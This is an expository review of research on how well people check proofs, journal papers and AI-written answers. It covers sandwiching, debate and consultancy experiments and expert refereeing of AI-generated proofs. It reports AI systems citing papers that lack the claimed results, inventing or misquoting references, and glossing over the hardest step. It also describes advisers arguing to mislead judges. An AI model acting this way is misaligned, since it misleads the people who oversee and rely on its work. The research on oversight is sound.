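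The Seldens' students tended to judge an argument by whether it made sense to them, which sometimes misled them. For example, confusing but irrelevant algebra took up much of their attention, while an argument that assumed its conclusion read smoothly. One student spent 15 minutes on a proof with multiple errors, then accepted it apart from what he took to be a minor slip in notation. When asked how they read proofs, the students said they went step by step and read more than once. Several said they would try an example, but few had done so.

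Mathematicians may not describe their own checking accurately. Several of Weber's participants said that they read through a proof for the big picture before going back to the details. Someone reading this way should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study first looked at it, on average, halfway through their reading time.

Inglis and Alcock wondered whether Weber's participants had described how they read a proof to understand it rather than to check it. A later experiment makes that less likely. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to read one proof for understanding and another for validity, and found negligible differences in how they read. Longer proofs might still call for an overview first. The result also suggests that telling people to check an argument does little to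 change how they read it.

Among the 109 mathematicians in the 2013 study, those who rejected the calculus argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because people who reject an argument can usually point to something specific, while people who accept it have only failed to find a fault. If the same holds for other kinds of answer, a confident rejection deserves more weight than a confident acceptance. Checkers who seek a second opinion only when unsure would also miss many cases that need one, because someone who has overlooked an error often has no reason to feel unsure.

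### Errors planted in journal papers

Journals routinely ask researchers to check each other's work, and several research teams have tested how well they do it by deliberately putting errors into papers. Fiona Godlee and colleagues ran one such trial in 1998. Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger one in 2008, with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal.

*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says the 2008 trial invited 607 reviewers and gave them three published reports of randomised trials, with the authors' names removed and nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, adds that there were also five minor errors and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, reviewers found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, so they missed around two-thirds or more.

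Reviewers also differed a good deal. Reviewers of one paper found an average of 2.6 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If they were all equally likely to notice any given error, and noticing one didn't affect their chances of noticing another, luck would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. The larger spread suggests that they differed in skill or effort. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in studies of this kind no reviewer found all the errors, and some found none.

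How much a second reviewer would help depends on whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors, one reviewer would find 2.6 on average. Two working independently would find about 4.5 between them, and three would find nearly six. Now suppose each reviewer has an 87% chance of noticing each of three easy errors and no chance of noticing the other six. One reviewer would still find 2.6 on average, but two would find only 2.9, and no number of reviewers would find more than three.

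These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection without listing the rest. But counting planted errors doesn't measure false rejection, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would get full marks.

Planted errors may also differ from those authors make. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of the faults already present in a set of randomised trials, where reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. That share is even lower than in the planted-error studies, but many reporting deficiencies are omissions, which may be harder to notice than errors.

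Training peer reviewers has not clearly improved their reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials, with 616 reviewers in total, that tested workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring and feedback from editors. It found no effect on the quality of the reviews, but the trials' results varied widely and the pooled estimate was imprecise, so a modest benefit is possible. In the one trial that recorded time, trained reviewers took 117 minutes on average and untrained reviewers took 109.

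Most of this evidence concerns brief training and scores the review as a whole rather than counting the errors caught. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that short courses either failed to raise subjective ratings of review quality or raised them only temporarily. It also reports that editors tend to give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, and it suggests trying longer programmes and practice on test manuscripts. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* raises the possibility that it is too late to teach researchers by the time they start reviewing. It cites evidence that reviewers get worse over time, which would mean that practice alone is not enough to improve them.

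### Time, volunteers and the source of the errors

Nearly everyone in these studies worked quickly. Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians spent about 13 minutes reading six arguments, or roughly two minutes each. GPQA's non-experts had half an hour or more per question, and the journal reviewers took a little under two hours per paper. By contrast, a specialist might spend days or weeks on an important new proof. More time would probably help on some tasks. The Seldens' students improved a good deal within an hour, although an interviewer prompted them. GPQA's non-experts already had plenty of time for a multiple-choice question, and their scores suggest that they lacked knowledge.

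The participants were also volunteers with little to lose from a wrong verdict. Loughborough paid each person £8. Weber's mathematicians were fairly young and all worked at one regional university, and he warns that the results may not apply to people at elite research institutions. In the *BMJ* trial, the share of invited reviewers who did not review a paper ranged from 14% to 31%, depending on the paper. If those who took part were more conscientious than those who did not, the average reviewer is worse than the trial's results suggest.

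These tests also differ from ordinary use because the participants had good reason to expect errors. Three of the Seldens' four arguments were invalid, and the students checking them knew they came from other students' take-home tests. Someone reading answers from a system that is nearly always right has less reason to expect errors.

The main limitation of the proof and peer-review studies is that people, not AI, made all the errors. The Loughborough mathematicians caught every mistaken argument, but there were only three, and beginners had written two of them for homework. Those two misuse symbols in ways that would make an experienced reader immediately suspicious. A language model can write a faulty argument that is well organized and uses clean notation, without the clumsiness that led five of the 12 mathematicians to reject a sound proof.

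## Tests of people checking with AI help

Someone who cannot check an answer alone can ask a language model for help, often the same model that gave the answer. To test whether this works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the participants don't.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments on tasks where a model does better than the non-expert participants but worse than experts. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. One of Cotra's examples was testing whether people with no medical training could get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. If a model outperformed every specialist, everyone would be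 in the non-experts' position, but there would be no one able to mark the results.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at high-school to professional level. The other group answered 100 questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. On both tasks, people who could question the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

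Those results come from eight people. Each group had five members, but the researchers left out one from each because that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). This makes sense, because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the participants' own abilities.

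### Knowing, deferring and catching errors

A person with a model's help can reach the right answer by already knowing it, by deferring to the model, or by noticing that the model is wrong and working out what is right. Only the last involves catching an error, but the first two together can be enough for the person to score higher than the model.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, spread evenly across those the model gets right and wrong. If this person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 72%, which is 12 points above the model, without evaluating any of its answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would score 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points.

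Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the transcripts from Bowman's experiment. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. One might expect longer conversations to go with better answers if participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model, as Bowman and colleagues had suggested.

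This evidence is indirect. People probably ask more about harder questions, which could produce the same pattern even if the asking helped. Prior knowledge also can't explain the gain on the stories, because they were fiction. On that task, Recchia's group found no link between a conversation's length and its success. Participants may have gained there by combining the model's ability to process the whole story with their own reasoning about it.

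### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and an invented language because participants were unlikely to know the answers. In Study 1, the experiment with 192 people described earlier, participants were right 55% of the time before seeing anything from the model, compared with 50% for guessing. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always deferring to it.

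The model got exactly one of each participant's four questions wrong, which gave participants 192 chances to correct it. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, fewer than the 96 expected from coin tosses. On the other 576 questions, the overall score implies that they failed to settle on the model's right answer about 103 times. Participants could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but departing from its advice lost them more right answers than it gained.

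The researchers then read the 72 conversations that preceded a successful correction:

- In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or both.
- In 20, the model simply supported the right answer this time, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand.
- In 6, the participant learned nothing useful from the model and was right anyway.
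- In 4, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant.
- In the last 2, one participant already knew the answer and the other broke the rules by asking an outside source.

So participants appear to have caught the model's error in about 40 of the 192 cases, or 21%. In many of those cases, they relied on the model contradicting itself. That would not work with a model that gave the same wrong answer however they asked, or with one that was good at deceiving people.

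Participants who had first read arguments for both answers finished at 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the rest. Only the second group was significantly less accurate than the model, which scored 75%. Although the arguments had helped when the model was wrong, people who had not read them gave better calibrated probabilities overall. They trusted the model more, and it was usually right, so deferring to it also improves calibration scores in this setting.

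In Study 2, people had more time and access to a search engine. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving final estimates. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list, written by the same model, of things to look up. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others.

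Another ten people researched the same questions with no AI help, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two outperformed all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Most of those 106 scored within a few points of the model's 75%, as one would expect if they usually accepted its answers. Seeing the answers may have lowered the highest scores and raised the lowest, but ten people are too few to establish that, and they were not part of the randomised comparison.

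On average, the research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A sensible checker could also become more confident in some wrong answers. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, and one of them is false if the answer is wrong. Someone who looks up three of the claims has a 70% chance of missing the false one. A checker who started out 75% confident in the answer and found nothing wrong should then be 81% confident. For the other 30% of wrong answers, the checker finds the false claim and should lose all confidence. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to 57% in this example, but in Study 2 it rose.

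Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. A related problem is automation bias, where people assume a machine's output is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Participants' explanations fit both. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Another, who still didn't understand the legal question after researching it, leaned towards the AI's answer because they thought AI is right more often than not.

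The lists of things to look up were not much use either. Domain experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions the model got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the participants who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

This design is unusually informative because it collects three estimates. The first shows what participants knew beforehand, the second shows how far they moved towards the model's answer just from reading it, and the third shows what their own research added. But neither of Recchia's experiments included mathematics or physics, where a reader can sometimes test an answer directly instead of searching for a source that contradicts it.

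### Debate and consultancy

Researchers who test debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters have assigned. The judge can question the adviser, but no opponent replies. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so deferring to the adviser is no better than guessing.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy on questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters and consultants, most of them from New York University's debate team, had access to the stories and could show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates, judges began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, so prior knowledge played little part. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy,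 although the debates were about a third shorter.

The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the errors after consultancies, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of the errors after debates. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as the experts become more skilled. But they found no difference between the two methods when they put GPT-4 in the expert roles, possibly because the model was not good enough at arguing or deceiving.

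Khan and colleagues also found in 2024 that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes. The advisers in that study were language models of different strengths. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In both experiments, the advisers knew more than the judge only because they could see a text that the judge could not. A genuine quotation from the text can settle disputes of that kind. But a judge who sees every line of a physics derivation may still not know whether a step is valid.

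In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in short turns, with no text that was hidden from the participants. Participants chose a statement before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

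The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterwards. In the consultancy group, the number went from 41 to 39 of 80. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so answering at random the second time would also have improved its score. Its final score is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

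Two other results from the same experiment may be more useful in practice. In the conditions where people judged a debate on the statement in question, they were right 61% of the time afterwards, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Combining several judges' answers by majority vote also raised accuracy, from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Judges who discussed the question with each other after the debate did no better than before the discussion.

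Debate may also reduce misplaced confidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about it, and both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who judged a claim wrongly both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with consultancy as with debate.

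### When the adviser chooses its own side

Outside experiments, a model usually gives the answer it rates as most likely to be correct. Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, is closer to this than tests that assign the adviser an answer. Switching to open consultancy can reverse the ranking of two methods, even if people judge equally well in both settings.

Suppose a judge who hears a single adviser accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, while a judge who hears a debate is right 85% of the time whichever side is true. If the adviser is right in 95% of cases when it can choose, the results are:

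| How the judge decides | Adviser assigned a side (right 50% of the time) | Adviser picks a side (right 95% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 50% | 95% |
| Listens to the adviser and decides | 75% | 88.5% |
| Listens to a debate and decides | 85% | 85% |

Debate does ten points better than the other method when the experimenters assign the sides, but 3.5 points worse when the adviser chooses. In the second case, both methods do worse than accepting every answer without reading it. Real judges' error rates would differ between the two settings, because people who know that an adviser is usually right tend to accept more of its answers. An adviser's own mistakes may also be harder or easier to spot than a false answer it has been told to defend.

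Assigning sides tests whether judges can cope with an adviser that tries to mislead them, and it makes advisers argue for wrong answers as often as right ones. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case for training on human preferences. It is a weak test of whether a person adds anything to a model that is usually right. Open consultancy is a better comparison for that question. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy.

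### Novices with stronger models

Recchia's experiments used models from 2023. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some novices could compare answers from several stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology tasks, access to the models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

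Novices using AI models outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, including one where they scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts were at a disadvantage, since they could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novice sample was also small, as only ten novices, none with a science background, took the multiple-choice and short written tests.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, experts 33%, and novices with models 25%. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, which makes this result hard to interpret.

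Most of the novices (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models.

Comparison with the internet-only group shows that the gain came from the models, not from prior knowledge or ordinary searching. The study can't show how well novices caught errors, because they chose which models to ask and how, and so had no single answer to accept or reject on each question.

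Zhang's results fit a pattern reported earlier in a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. The review covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but they did better than either alone when the people were better.

### Which of a model's errors people can correct

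People can improve on a model only where it is wrong and they are right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often that happens. They compared the answers of more than 420 people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about science, general facts, long texts and deception. The majority answer among the people who saw each question was right when the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, while the model was right and the majority wrong on roughly 28%.

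Even that 8.9% is hard to use, because someone has to identify those questions. Xu and colleagues tried sending a question to people when the model's confidence was low or the people's confidence was high. The best version of this rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for their study to distinguish from chance. The model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

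On GPQA Diamond, individuals scored 38% and the model scored 68%. The 38% is surprisingly high because GPQA's skilled non-experts scored only 34% on the full set, which was less strictly filtered. Some participants may have found answers online or used AI themselves, which is hard to rule out in this kind of study.

Xu's group also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where that answer was wrong. So most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's preferred answer when it was right. People tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second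 was correct.

Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones where the model's confidence was low. It helped on some tasks but lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 41.7 points, though that result comes from very few questions. It also failed on every question about deception. The model broke down the conversations in these questions by surface topic, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

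### Deferring when the error is in plain sight

In most of these experiments, people may defer because they lack the knowledge to do otherwise. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed that reason by giving 1,339 Greek teachers a list of which of a student's five answers were correct, along with a score of 5 out of 10 for the exercise. The fair score was 8 for some teachers, who saw four correct answers, and 2 for others, who saw only one. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had.

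When the score was too low, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Adjusted for teachers' backgrounds, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the score was too high, the label made no clear difference, so teachers don't simply trust whatever a machine tells them. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers may see strictness as a sign of competence, but this explanation is tentative because teachers were asked for their opinions of the grader only after they had given their marks.

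The label also had a small effect compared with the suggested score. Even when they believed a colleague had given the 5, teachers left marks well below the fair score, although they had a list of the correct and incorrect answers. Because everyone had this list, differences in knowledge cannot explain the gap between the two labels. The experiment isolates deference and provides little evidence about whether teachers could find a hidden error.

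People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If reviewers of scientific answers do the same, they will check a model's most confident mistakes least carefully.

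## Expert review of AI-written proofs and of exam answer keys

Unlike most people in the experiments on AI help, domain experts have the knowledge to judge an answer for themselves, and in 2026 they had more and more AI-written proofs to read. The most detailed record of their verdicts comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose questions from their own research that they have answered but not yet published. AI systems therefore can't look up the answers, and reviewers can compare the AI proofs with a human one.

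### The February batch

First Proof published ten problems on 5 February 2026 and released the solutions eight days later. It did not grade anyone's attempts, so the AI companies that took part had to find their own experts.

OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten problems as soon as the deadline had passed. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on 20 February, OpenAI says it first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis persuaded it that the answer was wrong. It still gave five answers a high chance of being correct and had several others under review. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the team was particularly pleased when the model solved problems 4 and 6, because many of them knew those fields. Even a company that employs many mathematicians may have few who can judge a given proof.

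Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, in FirstProof. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that two versions of the agent answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered. At least two academic mathematicians assessed the answers to each problem, and the team asked for more opinions when the experts were unsure. Of the 12 answers, the experts unanimously accepted eight, split over one and rejected three. Another Gemini model had already checked all 12.

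One of the three failures was a proof for problem 7. It relied on the claim that if a shape has a symmetry that moves every point and undoes itself when repeated, then the shape's Euler characteristic (a signed count of the pieces that make up the shape) must be even. The proof did not establish certain finiteness conditions needed to justify this claim by pairing the pieces. The claim looks obvious without them because the symmetry seems to sort the pieces into pairs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes this error as "highly concealed", but the official comments on the problem had named the fallacy, so anyone who had read them knew what to look for.

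The split verdict concerned problem 8, in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists read the solution before the deadline and all judged it correct. A mathematician inside the company had reservations, so the team asked more people. Five of seven experts accepted the solution, and two, including one specialist in the field, considered it incomplete.

None of the experts had found an error, but most thought parts of two steps were vague, especially where the proof smooths a surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along the edges. They disagreed about whether a proof with that much missing detail was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard the team had chosen. Weber's mathematicians disagreed in the same way about the unexplained step in a student's proof.

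Unanimous approval from a few experts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If a team consulted only three of those seven experts, chosen at random, all three would accept the solution 29% of the time, and the team would report that the experts agreed.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For its second batch, First Proof ran the AI systems itself and organised the grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs by university teams, which call commercial models many times to write and criticise a proof. The four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems rather than 40, because a technical fault left one system without an answer to problem 6.

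Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to judge the solutions. Each solution carried a random animal name instead of the name of the system, and two or three specialists reviewed it. They chose between four ratings:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that an author could readily correct.
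- *Major revisions*: there is a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

A solution passed if it got one of the top two ratings. The editors told referees who were unsure whether an error was minor or major to call it minor if a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. That rule keeps referees from rejecting such proofs for clumsy writing, which put off some of the Loughborough mathematicians.

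The editors combined the referees' recommendations into a final verdict on each solution:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus may be better than the results in its row, because timeouts corrupted some of its runs.

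Problem 7 was the only one on which all four systems passed. It asked whether a certain kind of space can always be shrunk to a point, and one counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. Referees had less to check answers against on the other problems, and an answer key would have been little use on two of them. Problem 9 asked for a way to interpret certain coefficients by counting, and the referees passed three different answers, none of which matched the human one. On problem 5, ProofCouncil took a different route from the human proof and reached a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

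Referees disagreed less than the February split might suggest. One referee rated one of ProofCouncil's solutions "essentially flawless" and another rated it "minor revisions", but both ratings are passes. The referees debated whether another of its solutions deserved rejection or major revisions, and one referee placed a ChatGPT solution between the same two ratings. Both of those solutions failed under either rating.

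*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a later paper by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), could give a different impression because it kept only 16 of the 39 solutions, all ones on which the referees agreed. Barkallah and colleagues were building a test for AI graders. On the advice of First Proof's organisers, they first discarded the solutions of one system whose proofs each contained many errors. That system was evidently Momus, and dropping its ten solutions leaves 29. From these they kept a solution only if every referee had asked for major revisions or every referee had called it essentially flawless. This also removed solutions that every referee had rated "minor revisions", such as ProofCouncil's answer to problem 3.

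Of the 16 solutions, 13 are flawed and three are correct. Leaving Momus aside, the editors also failed 13 solutions, ten by rejection and three by major revisions. Barkallah's group therefore seems to have counted rejections as flawed and kept every solution the editors failed. If so, no referee passed any of those solutions, and the 13 solutions that dropped out had all passed.

The clear test for borderline cases may have helped produce this agreement. The referees' verdicts were also not fully independent, because the referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to make their own judgments. They also had a human proof to compare with. Two solutions reached the opposite of the true answer, and the referees rejected both. With an open problem, nobody would have known in advance which answer was true.

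Abouzaid and colleagues also announced a third batch for August to October 2026, with a similar process.

### Where the errors were

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems behind the June solutions repeatedly worked out routine parts of an argument in great detail, then passed quickly over the hardest step. Sometimes the systems wrote that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", and sometimes they cited papers that did not contain the claim. A reader who samples a few lines of such a proof will mostly see careful, correct work.

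Some of the bad citations were easy to expose. Larry Guth of MIT had contributed problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT's solution quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the problem and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which has no such theorem. The rest of the proof followed trivially. All three referees noticed the false citation, and a non-expert could have found it by checking the paper, if they could tell that none of its results was the same theorem in different words.

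Problem 3 took more work. It asks when a weighted sum of biased coin tosses has a good enough chance of reaching its average. Moonshot and ChatGPT each relied on two lemmas that they presented as known, but none of the cited sources seems to contain them. A lemma missing from its cited source could still be true, but the referees constructed a counterexample to Moonshot's version of one lemma. They also pointed out that a slightly weaker statement than ChatGPT's version would be a form of an open conjecture, so ChatGPT's proof had assumed something that may be harder to prove than the problem itself.

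In problem 5, ChatGPT's proof misquoted a real theorem. The problem asks whether a randomly disturbed equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. The proof cited a property as holding everywhere, but the theorem gives it only "almost everywhere", which allows a set of exceptions too small to affect any probability. Those exceptions were the main difficulty in the problem, and ChatGPT had identified this property as the key point of its solution. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Someone who looked up the citation would find a theorem on the right subject and might well stop there.

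Referees debated between rejection and major revisions for one solution, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8. The solution presented a crucial assertion as a fact from the literature and gave two citations, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the assertion was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a lot of time on it and came up with some ideas for a proof, so they were doing part of the research as well as checking the answer.

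Problems with references were common even in solutions that passed. Referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, and in at least 12 of these a citation was wrong, irrelevant or invented. On problem 2, about a piecewise-flat version of the Möbius band, two passing solutions followed an earlier proof by Richard Schwartz down to the letters in his diagrams without citing it. Leaving out the citation doesn't make a proof wrong, but readers lose the easiest way to check it, which is to compare it with the original. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported similar criticism that two of the ten mathematical results OpenAI released in August used earlier ideas without proper credit.

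Correct proofs could be hard to check as well. One referee for problem 6 found the arguments in a flawless solution so tangled and unmotivated that they were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another correct proof used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to work out what it meant. A third had a misleading or false overview halfway through, although every technical step was right. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 had the right approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it properly.

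At least five of the 19 rejected solutions were explicitly presented as partial or as having a gap, so the referees did not have to discover that these proofs were unfinished. Counting all 22 failures as errors that experts caught would overstate how many errors the referees had to find.

### Right answers to the wrong question

A proof can be valid and still not answer the intended question. The largest screening of this kind used an earlier version of Aletheia. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's team ran it on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Erdős's questions. The agent discarded most of its own attempts, and human experts examined the rest.

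| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that experts could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |

The experts found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 answers (68.5%). Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading that Erdős would not have intended, often one that made the problem trivial. Of the remaining 13, five seemed to be new solutions. For the other eight, the agent had found a solution that was already published.

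Someone who could check every line of logic perfectly, but knew nothing else about the problems, would have accepted all 63. Fifty of those acceptances would have been mistakes, judged by the intended meaning of the problems in the database. Recognising these mistakes requires knowing what makes a problem interesting to people in the field, and finding the eight published solutions requires knowing the literature.

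The share of AI-approved proofs that experts also accept depends heavily on the problems and the system. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from recent mathematics papers. Journal reviewers read 44 proofs that an AI judge had accepted, and they agreed with the judge on 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs. With only 10 to 20 proofs per model, chance alone could produce that range.

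The person who posed a question is well placed to notice when a system has misread it. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and sent their system's answers back to those researchers. Of the 21 answers that received verdicts, five were complete solutions and two looked promising but still needed checking. Eight made useful partial progress, four had no apparent errors but made no progress, and two correctly solved easier versions of the problems.

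No reviewer called a claimed solution to the stated problem false, in sharp contrast to the Erdős screening. ProofCouncil used newer models and ran for up to a day on each problem in its final round, so a real improvement is plausible. But nine of the 30 researchers had not replied, and nothing shows how thoroughly the others read, since someone who replies "no apparent errors" to a proof that looks unsolicited may have read it for ten minutes or for an afternoon.

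Even specialists can interpret a term differently from an AI system. One of Aletheia's February answers relied on an old meaning of "slice filtration" that differs from modern usage. The reviewers classified the answer as a misinterpretation and did not check whether its mathematics was correct.

### From one counterexample to 722 manuscripts

The May 2026 counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture received much closer attention than most AI-written proofs will. After Litt had read the argument, nine mathematicians rewrote it in a shorter form. Rewriting a proof is a demanding check because people who rebuild an argument in their own terms are likely to get stuck on a step that only sounded convincing in the original wording. Sawin later improved the exponent, which gave the result further support because he had to understand why the construction works. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances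 in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said the result had already inspired further work.

That solution, though, was a single paper on a famous problem. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once, all written by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

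In the introduction to its repository, OpenAI warned that some results had been checked more than others, and that those without a formal, machine-checkable proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

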